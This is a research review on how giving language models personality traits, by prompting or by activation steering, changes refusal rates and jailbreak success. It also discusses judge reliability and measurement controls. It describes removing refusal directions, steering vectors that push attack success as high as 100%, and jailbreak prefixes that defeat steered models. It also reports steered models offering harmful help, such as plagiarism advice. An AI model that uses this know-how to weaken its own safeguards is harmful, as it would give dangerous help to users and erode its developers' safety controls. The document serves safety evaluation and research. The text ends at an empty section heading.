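# How steering language models toward prosocial traits affects refusal and attack success

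## How is a model given a trait, and what is refusal inside it?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This training teaches the model to refuse some requests. For example, it should explain how income tax works but decline to help with tax fraud. The training also gives the model a manner, such as brisk, warm, cautious or playful, which developers often want to adjust afterwards. A companion app company may want more empathy, while a bookkeeping software company may want more diligence.

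Making an assistant kinder could lead it to refuse harmful requests more often, less often, or as often as before. It might refuse more often because a person of good character does not help a stranger hurt someone, and a model with a better character should decline for the same reason. It might refuse less often because kind people dislike saying no, and a model pushed to be accommodating may accommodate even a user who asks for something dangerous. Or manner and refusal may have little to do with each other inside the model, in which case a developer can change the model's manner without affecting refusal.

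### Kindness and compliance

Most studies of personality in language models take their traits from the Big Five, the model of human personality that psychologists use most. A person falls somewhere between low and high on each of its five dimensions. Openness covers curiosity and creativity, conscientiousness covers self-control and diligence, and extraversion covers energy and boldness around other people. Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety and low mood. Many papers call the Big Five OCEAN, after the initials of the five dimensions.

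A prosocial trait is a disposition to benefit or cooperate with others. Of the Big Five personality traits, agreeableness is the most clearly prosocial. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports that researchers associate it with prosociality more often than the other four, and that its core motive is to keep relations harmonious. The case for conscientiousness is weaker. *How Conscientiousness Influences Prosocial Behavior Among Adolescents* describes it as self-discipline and adherence to social norms, and cites a few studies in which it predicted prosocial behaviour, but *Measuring Prosocial Tendencies in Germany*, a questionnaire study, found no correlation between the two. Safety researchers Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) nonetheless combined the two traits in *Persona Non Grata*. They built 25 personas,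 or characters for a model to present, from Big Five traits, and the one they call prosocial is high in both agreeableness and conscientiousness, so it is as much a rule-follower as it is kind.

Kindness is also different from compliance, although the two are linked in people. Agreeableness has two narrower parts, compassion and politeness. In the German study, both were associated with altruism and with "compliant" prosocial behaviour, which means helping when asked. For most requests the difference hardly matters, since the kind response is also what the user wants. It matters when a request is harmful, because kindness towards the person who would get hurt requires refusing the user.

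Research on language models often blurs this distinction. Sycophancy, for example, is often described as "excessive agreeableness and flattery", while other studies treat agreeableness as a virtue. But a model can be kind without complying. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and from versions of it that researchers had trained to have different personalities. Asked where to buy steroids, the original model declined in one short sentence. The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, the sarcastic version made a joke about bodybuilders, and the poetic version talked about rivers and patience. Lambert counts all of these answers as refusals.

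### Three ways of giving a trait

The easiest way to give a model a trait is to ask for it in the system prompt, a text that the developer places before the conversation and the model reads along with everything the user writes. Li and colleagues used descriptions of about 50 words. In a stronger variant, they added five harmless sample dialogues in which the assistant behaved in character. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so the trait disappears when the prompt is removed.

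In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on text that shows the trait, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Developers call this character training when the aim is a stable set of values and traits that the model shows by default. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models to encourage curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. According to Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the model writes questions related to a trait, answers them, and then ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Lambert cites research in which fine-tuned personalities held up better than prompted ones and did better than activation steering. He adds that, as of 2026, the core trade-offs of character training are unknown.

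Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. It intervenes in the computation while the model runs, and to see how, one needs a rough picture of that computation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers usually some thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

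$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes from the current token and the tokens before it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given point are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, a researcher with access to the model's internals can add a vector to it too.

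What to add comes from an old observation about language models, that concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Lambert traces it to Word2vec, an early system in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", landed close to "queen". For a personality trait, the researcher collects a set $S^+$ of responses that show the trait and a set $S^-$ of responses that do not, records the activation $a$ at one layer for each response, and subtracts the averages:

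$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

The result $v$ is the steering vector. While the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away.

A residual stream only two numbers wide can illustrate the arithmetic. If activations average (3, 1) over responses with the trait and (2, 3) over responses without it, the steering vector is (3, 1) − (2, 3) = (1, −2). If a new request then produces the activation (1, 3), steering at strength 0.5 changes it to (1, 3) + 0.5 × (1, −2) = (1.5, 2). At strength 2 the result is (3, −1), and at strength −1 it is (0, 5). The later layers process the new values as if the model had computed them without steering.

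Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because the methods differ. Li and colleagues rescale every steering vector to length 1 before they multiply it. The vector (1, −2) has a length of about 2.24, so a strength of 1 would move the activation less than half as far under their convention as under the plain formula. But they add the vector at eight consecutive layers (8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B), where other researchers use one. For a persona with two traits, they add the two rescaled vectors together. The suitable strength also depends on the model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2-9B at a strength of 100 and Llama-3-8B at 2.5, after searching for the strength that suited each. In every model, the text becomes incoherent above some strength because the added vector overwhelms the rest of the stream.

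### From a written description to a vector

The formula needs two sets of responses for every trait. Chen and colleagues automated this step in a 2025 paper, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. Their method starts from a trait's name and a plain-language description of it. A strong language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, one designed to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean of the suppressed group from the mean of the other group. They do this at many layers and keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. This is a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait.

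To check that each vector produced the trait it was named for, the researchers added it to the stream and read the output. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and studied mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). They also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, of which only politeness is close to a prosocial trait. Much of the work was about preventing bad traits, and one proposal was to add a trait's vector during training so that the model does not acquire the trait itself.

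Feng and colleagues, whose work Lambert describes, have since applied the method to the Big Five personality dimensions, extracting ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension. They label the high end of agreeableness "compassionate" and the low end "self-interested", and the ends of conscientiousness "dependable" and "careless". Vectors from different dimensions were nearly at right angles to one another. For nine of the ten, the measured personality score rose almost exactly in proportion to the steering strength. This suggests that a developer could set a model's whole personality by adjusting the strengths of the ten vectors.

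*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that picture. They extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5, and had a language model score how strongly each answer showed the trait on a scale of 0 to 100. For some traits, the score rose with the steering strength. Others already scored 70 or more without steering and gained at most 10 points from it, including the empathy of a good clinician in both models. A developer who steers such a model towards empathy may therefore change its other behaviour more than its empathy. For a few traits, no vector could be extracted. For "evil", gpt-oss-20b would not write the sample responses, so there was nothing to average.

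A steering vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of responses, whether or not the trait description mentions it. If the compassionate responses are also more obliging, the compassion vector will also encode some obligingness. A vector's name is therefore weak evidence of how it affects refusal.

### The refusal direction

The same subtraction works on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave chat models harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream after the model had read each instruction but before it answered. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at many layers and positions, and for each model kept the one that controlled refusal best as the refusal direction.

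Researchers tested the refusal direction by removing it and by adding it. When they removed it, by setting to zero the part of every activation that lies along it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Because refusal changed when the researchers changed the direction, the result shows more than a correlation. Removing the direction barely lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks, except on a test of truthfulness. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it is a danger for models whose weights are public, but ordinary users of closed models can't use it.

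A harmful instruction differs from a harmless one in two ways, however: it is harmful, and the model tends to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates these. Chat software wraps each instruction in formatting tokens, a few of which come after the user's last word. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. After the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving out the closing tokens cut the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A personality trait might therefore leave the representation of harm intact but make it less likely to lead to refusal.

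Later work has also found more than one refusal direction, contrary to the "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. In others, the model declined because the question was incomplete or because it lacked the ability to answer. The directions were related but distinct, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording. Removing directions had less uniform effects. When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests it should decline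 for other reasons.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of these directions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few directions at right angles to each other, with no negative weights, and most of the mixtures controlled refusal. They could build cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as dimensions were added. They used the original averaged direction to help build the target answers for the search, which may limit how different the new directions could be.

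A developer can't conclude that steering a trait leaves refusal alone just because the trait vector is at right angles to the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues took two refusal directions at exact right angles and removed one from the residual stream. The other also grew weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear and mix directions that were separate when they entered.

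## How is a change in refusal measured, and what can mislead?

Researchers steer the model, send it requests and count each kind of response, because the angle between two vectors does not show whether a trait affects refusal. Along with the refusal rate on harmful requests, they often report the attack success rate (ASR) and the false refusal rate. ASR is the share of harmful requests that get a response a human or automatic judge labels unsafe. These requests may be plain or come with a jailbreak, an input written to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

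The refusal rate and the ASR need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond to a harmful request with a vague lecture or a string of repeated words, which is neither a refusal nor a usable answer. Strong steering makes such responses more common, so the refusal rate can fall by much more than the rate of usable harmful answers rises.

### The benchmarks

Several sets of requests appear often in research on refusal. AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of about 500 harmful instructions, and many papers have scored responses to it only by checking for a refusal phrase. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests in its test set, sorted by subject and type of request, and includes a classifier that judges whether a response carries out the request. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation, and matches them with 100 harmless requests on similar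 subjects. SORRY-Bench spreads about 450 unsafe requests evenly over some 45 narrow topics, so that a few common topics can't dominate the average, and scores whether the response fulfils the request.

StrongREJECT has about 300 harmful questions in six categories, and its judge scores each response from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and any other response gets a high score only if it is both specific and convincing. XSTest mainly tests for false refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. It records whether the model complies, refuses or partly refuses, so a model that refuses everything does badly on the harmless prompts.

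### Keyword detectors, classifiers and model judges

The simplest judge is a keyword detector, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any response without one as compliance. It gives the same result every time, but it measures only wording, which changes with the model's personality. The poetic version of Llama refused a question about steroids by talking about rivers, and a detector would count that as compliance if the response contained no listed phrase. The detector can also count compliance as refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that some steered responses opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content. If the disclaimer contains a listed phrase, the detector counts a refusal.

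Researchers can label responses with a classifier, a model trained to label text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to detect harmful content. Researchers can also have a general chat model grade responses using a list of rules suited to the study. Korznikov and colleagues instructed their judge, the open model Qwen3-8B, to ignore disclaimers and to label incoherent or repetitive text as safe.

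*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 responses from HarmBench. It reports each judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that are flagged). A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful responses but wrongly flagged some harmless ones. Three chat models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall missed 94% of the harmful responses, so almost any model would have looked safe if tested with that judge.

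The verdicts of the chat models used as judges were also easy to change. When the researchers added innocent framing around harmful text but left the text itself intact, these judges reversed their verdicts in 57 to 100% of cases. A single refusal sentence before the text was often enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), another study of judges, cites research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model steered towards warmth may well apologise more, so a judge could rate it safer because of its tone.

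Steering changes how a model writes, which can change the judge's error rate. The judge's errors may therefore not cancel out when a researcher compares a steered model with an unsteered one, as they largely would if the judge made the same errors on both.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well automatic judges work on unfamiliar material. People labelled 6,642 responses that four open models had given to plain requests and to several kinds of attack, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, these were hard cases, because the labellers saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The labellers also counted a response as harmful if the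 model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked, so their labels measure the model's willingness to help more than whether its help was usable.

Some attacks unintentionally exploit a judge's mistakes. One kind draws many responses to the same request and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One suggested correction is to multiply the reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. If a judge flags 60% of responses and half of the flags are wrong, the corrected ASR is 30%. This removes false alarms but does not add back harmful responses that the judge missed.

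### An invented example

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests. Without steering, it refuses 95 and gives usable help on the other 5. With a kindness vector added, it refuses 40. Of the 55 new non-refusals, 27 are degenerate output, meaning incoherent text that gives no usable help. The other 28 give usable help.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 95 | 40 |
| Degenerate output | 0 | 27 |
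| Usable harmful help | 5 | 33 |
| ASR from a keyword detector | 5% | 60% |
| ASR from a judge of usable harm | 5% | 33% |

The keyword detector shows a rise of 55 percentage points, which measures how much the steering interferes with refusal. The judge of usable harm shows a rise of 28 points, which measures how much harmful help the steering adds. Real judges also make errors. If the error rates from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* carried over to this example, the dedicated classifier would flag about 38 of the steered responses, and the weakest chat model would flag about 2.

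At a much higher steering strength, all 100 responses might be gibberish. The keyword detector would then give an ASR of 100%. The judge of usable harm would give 0%, which would make the broken model look safer than the original. Reporting refusals, usable help and degenerate output separately avoids both mistakes.

### Controls, and what random vectors do

A fall in refusals after steering towards kindness does not by itself show that kindness caused it, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The researcher first needs a baseline from the same model without steering, given the same requests and attacks and scored by the same judge. A small change may also be noise if the test uses too few requests. For example, if a judge flags 5 out of 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 11%.

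Comparing a steered model with an unsteered baseline can't show whether a change in refusal comes from what the vector represents or from the disturbance of adding it. Any large vector pushes the residual stream into states that rarely occur in training, which might weaken refusal regardless of what the vector represents. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens controls for this.

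Korznikov and colleagues tested how random vectors affect refusal in several open chat models. For each model, they drew 1,000 random directions and added them one at a time to the residual stream at the middle layer, both while the model read the request and while it wrote the response. They scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the average activation length at that layer. The requests were the 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench, and without steering the models complied with none of them. People checked 100 responses that the judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with 94 of the verdicts.

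The main test used vector lengths that left the models' general abilities almost intact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were three quarters as long as an average activation, and adding them reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than 1%. Vectors of this length still change the activation a lot. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding the vector turns the activation by about 37 degrees.

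When steered with random vectors, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.6% of the harmful requests on average, and Qwen2.5-7B with 3.8%. The rates varied by subject. Llama, for example, complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those about sexual content. Steering can therefore lower refusal just by disturbing the model, even when the judge does not count incoherent text as a success.

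Random vectors also differ in their effects, which the averages don't show. Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 made Llama comply with at least five of the 100 requests. If a kindness vector of the same length led to five harmful answers, its effect would be no larger than that of many random vectors. One random vector is therefore a weak control. A careful study would compare the trait vector with the distribution of results from many random vectors. A trait vector that raised compliance by 40 points at that length would be far above the random average.

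Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison using meaningful vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Steering Llama with 1,000 of these, at a somewhat later layer, also gave 4.6% compliance over the whole benchmark. When they used a single harmful request and kept the layer and vector length the same, the concept vectors raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random ones. In these tests, a random vector would have caused most of the harm that came from steering towards a harmless concept.

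Testing at one steering strength is not enough, because the result depends on the strength. In the test with a single request, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% and then fell as stronger vectors made its text incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance reached 18% at the strongest setting tested, with vectors twice as long as an average activation. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors taken from a version of the model that they had trained to write insecure code. They counted a response only if judges rated it both harmful and coherent. This count also rose at low strengths, then fell at high ones as the text degenerated. A researcher who tested only a high strength could mistake the low count for better safety.

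A study also has to check that the trait appeared. Clinical empathy barely rose in the models that Zeng and colleagues steered, for example, so any drop in refusal could not be attributed to greater empathy. Finally, the study has to measure the false refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may be refusing more of everything, as happened when Joad and colleagues added refusal directions.

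### Efficacy and specificity

Most papers on steering test its efficacy, which is whether it changed the intended property. Specificity is whether it left everything else alone. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Control specificity means steering preserves a closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means this related behaviour also survives harder conditions, such as a jailbreak. They reviewed 12 earlier works on steering and found that two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

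In their own experiment, they tried to reduce false refusals by steering four open models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five steering methods, each adapted to preserve refusals of harmful requests. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts. Llama Guard 2 scored the responses for harmfulness, and the safety score is 1 minus that score.

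The table gives their results for the difference-of-averages method before and after steering. The first column of results is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model answered, and the other two are safety scores.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
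| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering achieved its aim in all four models. On plain harmful requests, safety fell slightly in three of them and rose slightly in Gemma. With a jailbreak, safety fell in all four, and in Llama-3.1-8B it halved. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed most of the loss. The other four methods also lowered safety under jailbreaks in every model, by between 0.05 and 0.30. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama-3.1-8B as 35 to 55%, which is relative to its starting score of 0.55 and equals 19 to 30 percentage points.

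Their proposed explanation is based on the models' activations. Adding a jailbreak before a harmful request moved its activations closer to those of harmless requests. A vector that encourages the model to answer requests that look harmless then also encourages it to answer the disguised request.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about kindness, because reducing false refusals acts on refusal itself. Goyal and Daumé also measure the loss against the unsteered model, so it is unclear how much of it a random vector of the same length would have caused. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar loss from steering aimed less directly at refusal. Vectors learned from harmless data, including some meant only to make a model answer in the JSON data format, weakened refusal and substantially increased jailbreak success.

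### Measuring side effects more widely

A developer may not know in advance which related behaviours to check. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) therefore test steered models on 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, invented facts, reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They steer a model towards one goal, such as fewer invented facts, and record how the other behaviours change. They call the unintended changes entanglement.

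They compute two numbers for each experiment. Let $y_d$ be the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, between 0 and 1, and let $y'_d$ be the steered model's score. Effectiveness is the average, over the datasets for the goal, of the share of possible improvement that steering achieved:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{main}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{main}}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

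A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{ood}}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

If three other scores change by 0, 0 and −0.30, entanglement is about 0.17. It would also be about 0.17 if the last score had risen by 0.30, because squaring removes the sign. Entanglement therefore shows that some score changed, but only the refusal score shows whether refusal got weaker.

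Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to three small open models. Social behaviours had the largest losses, up to 76%, while reasoning changed by less than 2%. The side effects were hard to predict from the steering goal. For example, steering models away from inventing facts moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed a model's next-word probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. When they dropped this limit, entanglement (side effects on other behaviours) often more than doubled.

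Their refusal experiments removed refusal on purpose, so they provide little evidence about accidental losses. None of their steering goals was a personality trait, but one produced a more relevant result. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given, it began to comply with some harmful requests, even though the system was set to apply the vector only to prompts that resembled the intended ones. Llama Guard 4 scored these responses, and its verdicts matched human labels in 96 of 100 sampled cases. But the models wrote only 64 tokens per response, so the test could miss a response that opens with a long disclaimer and complies later.

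## Is a prosocial persona equally safe when prompted and when steered?

A system prompt and a steering vector can target the same trait, but the prompt describes it in words that the model interprets along with the rest of its input, while the vector directly shifts the model's activations along a direction. That shift also changes anything else that depends on the direction, so the same persona could be safe with one method and unsafe with the other.

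### Prompted traits and moral questions

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, tested how prompting for Big Five traits changes scores on safety benchmarks. They wrote system prompts from lists of adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". The prompt for low conscientiousness, for instance, described the model as extremely messy, extremely lazy and extremely careless. They used five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, and checked the prompts with a 300-item personality questionnaire. The prompts worked, but they had more room to move scores in one direction than the other. GPT-4.1 started at 4.13 out of 5 for agreeableness, so a prompt for high agreeableness raised it only to about 4.9, while one for low agreeableness lowered it to 1.0.

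Low conscientiousness lowered three models' scores by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety benchmarks, including ETHICS, a set of moral questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of a false belief. The effect was smaller when Fitz and colleagues averaged over many rewordings of the prompt. Conscientious models then scored 69% on commonsense moral questions, compared with 55% for careless models, and 80% on TruthfulQA, compared with 67%. When the user disputed an answer, careless models changed it 76% of the time and conscientious models 29%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by only about 4 points, so a general loss of ability explains only part of the gap.

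Raising a trait had less effect than lowering it. High conscientiousness raised scores on questions about moral duties by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama-3-70B, but lowered them slightly in Llama-4. Fitz and colleagues recommend a default persona with high conscientiousness but only medium agreeableness.

None of these benchmarks measures refusal. They are multiple-choice tests, and a model that correctly labels tax fraud as wrong may still help with it. One of them, WMDP, tests knowledge that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Conscientious models scored higher on it than careless ones (74% against 68% in chemistry). Fitz and colleagues count the careless models' lower score as a loss of safety, although a model that knows less about weapons would normally be considered safer.

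### Twenty-five personas, three methods

Li and colleagues gave models the same 25 personas by prompting and by steering, and measured their answers to harmful requests. Ten personas set a single trait high or low, ten combine traits, four imitate the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and one is neutral. They computed each trait's steering vector from 200 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair showing the high end of the trait and the other the low end. To steer towards the low end, they negated the vector. In the main experiment, the steering strength was 1 for every model.

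Each model responded to about 380 harmful requests taken from published benchmarks and covering eight domains: medicine, finance, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, bias and manipulation. Llama Guard 3 labelled every response as safe or unsafe. In a check on 1,500 responses, its labels matched the majority verdict of three automatic judges 90.5% of the time, but it was one of the three.

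The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over the 24 personas with a high or low trait. The first results column shows the neutral persona for comparison.

| Model | Neutral persona, system prompt | System prompt | System prompt and sample dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
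| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Steering was by far the riskiest method on Llama-3.1-8B, but it was less risky than a system prompt on Gemma-3-27B and both Qwen3.5 models. A developer who tested Llama only with prompts, or Gemma only with steering, would have missed most of the danger. This is Li and colleagues' main conclusion, and the table supports it.

Under system prompts, the ranking of personas by danger was similar across the four models, with rank correlations between models of 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Antisocial and careless personas had the highest attack success rates, which fits the drops in benchmark scores that Fitz and colleagues found for low conscientiousness.

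### The conscientious and agreeable persona

The prosocial persona is high in conscientiousness and agreeableness. Its system prompt describes someone organised, thorough, efficient, sympathetic, kind and warm. The next table compares it with the careless persona, which is low in conscientiousness and average in every other trait. All figures are ASRs in percent.

| Model | Prosocial, prompted | Prosocial, steered | Careless, prompted | Careless, steered |
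|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 81.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.3 | 11.5 | 42.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5 | 23.5 | 35.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.8 | 1.5 | 47.0 | 4.0 |

On Llama, the prosocial persona was among the safest when prompted but the most dangerous when steered, more so than the Dark Triad personas. Li and colleagues call this the prosocial persona paradox, and it appeared in all eight domains. Switching from prompting to steering raised the ASR from 4% to 100% for requests about violence and from 2% to 54% for manipulation, the smallest increase. In one example, a user asked how to plagiarise without detection. The prompted model declined in two short sentences, while the steered one praised plagiarism as a vital part of academic work and began a numbered list of advice. The careless persona did the reverse, answering the same request in a rambling, casual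 manner when prompted and refusing when steered.

The prompted results also provide little evidence that kindness strengthens refusal. The prosocial persona had a slightly higher ASR than the neutral persona on all four models. High agreeableness alone lowered the ASR a little on Llama (from 3.3% to 2.7%) and Gemma (from 10.7% to 7.0%), but raised it on Qwen3.5-9B (from 2.8% to 10.2%) and Qwen3.5-27B (from 4.3% to 10.3%). High conscientiousness alone raised it on every model, with the largest increase on Gemma (from 10.7% to 19.3%). So a prompt can improve a model's answers to moral questions without making it refuse more.

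Part of these small rises may come from asking the model to play a person, whatever that person's traits. The neutral prompt describes the model as a helpful AI assistant, whereas the trait prompts describe it as a person with certain characteristics. The model may refuse less when it plays a person than when it plays an assistant.

One result suggests that a prompted prosocial persona can be quite unsafe. A persona called Calm Authority is listed as having the prosocial persona's high conscientiousness and agreeableness, plus low neuroticism. Its prompted ASR was 14.7% on Llama but 37% to 48% on the other three models. However, the trait list may contain errors, because the Calm Manipulator and Psychopathy personas have different listed traits but identical steered ASRs on all four models, as if they had received the same vector.

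### Tests of strength and expression

Li and colleagues ran several tests on Llama to check the objection that steering might simply induce the persona more strongly than prompting does.

The first experiment varied the steering strength from 0.25 to 2, using five of the 25 personas. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 11.3% at the lowest strength to 70.2% at the highest. Prompting the same five personas gave an average of about 21%, so steering at 0.25 was safer on average than prompting. But at every strength, the prosocial persona's ASR was at least as high as the careless persona's. At strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, the order of the personas was almost the reverse of their order under prompting (rank correlation −0.9), so steering did not merely amplify the effect of prompting.

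The evidence for a general reversal of the ranking is weaker than the evidence that the prosocial persona itself became dangerous. The correlation of −0.9 is based on only five personas. Li and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.037, but the usual approximation is poor for samples this small. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 10 give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083. With all 24 personas at strength 1, the rank correlation was only −0.37 (p = 0.074).

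The second test matched how strongly the two methods expressed the persona. Llama answered 50 everyday prompts as the careless persona, the prosocial persona, a Dark Triad composite and the neutral persona, and a separate language model rated the personality shown in each answer. Of the five steering strengths tried, a strength of 1 came closest on average to the prompted personas, and the main experiment had already used that strength. At that strength, the prosocial persona had an ASR of 81.8%, the Dark Triad composite 66.3% and the careless persona 29.5%. The prosocial persona's rise in ASR therefore did not come from an unusually strong display of the trait in ordinary conversation.

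This matches prompting and steering on what a reader would see in harmless answers, but not on how much each method disturbs the model's activations. A steering vector can greatly weaken refusal without making an answer about dinner plans sound any kinder.

The third test examined why adding sample dialogues to the system prompt had cut Llama's average ASR from 17.3% to 5.9%. Either the dialogues softened the persona, or any harmless dialogue makes the model behave more safely. Li and colleagues replaced them with neutral dialogues and removed the persona description. The ASR was 2.8%, against 3.3% for the model with neither dialogues nor a description, so harmless dialogues may lower it slightly by themselves. However, they ran this control once in place of each persona, and the ASR was 9.1% in place of the careless persona but 0.6% in place of the prosocial one. These results should have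 been about the same if the dialogues were truly neutral and the description was absent.

### The missing random vectors

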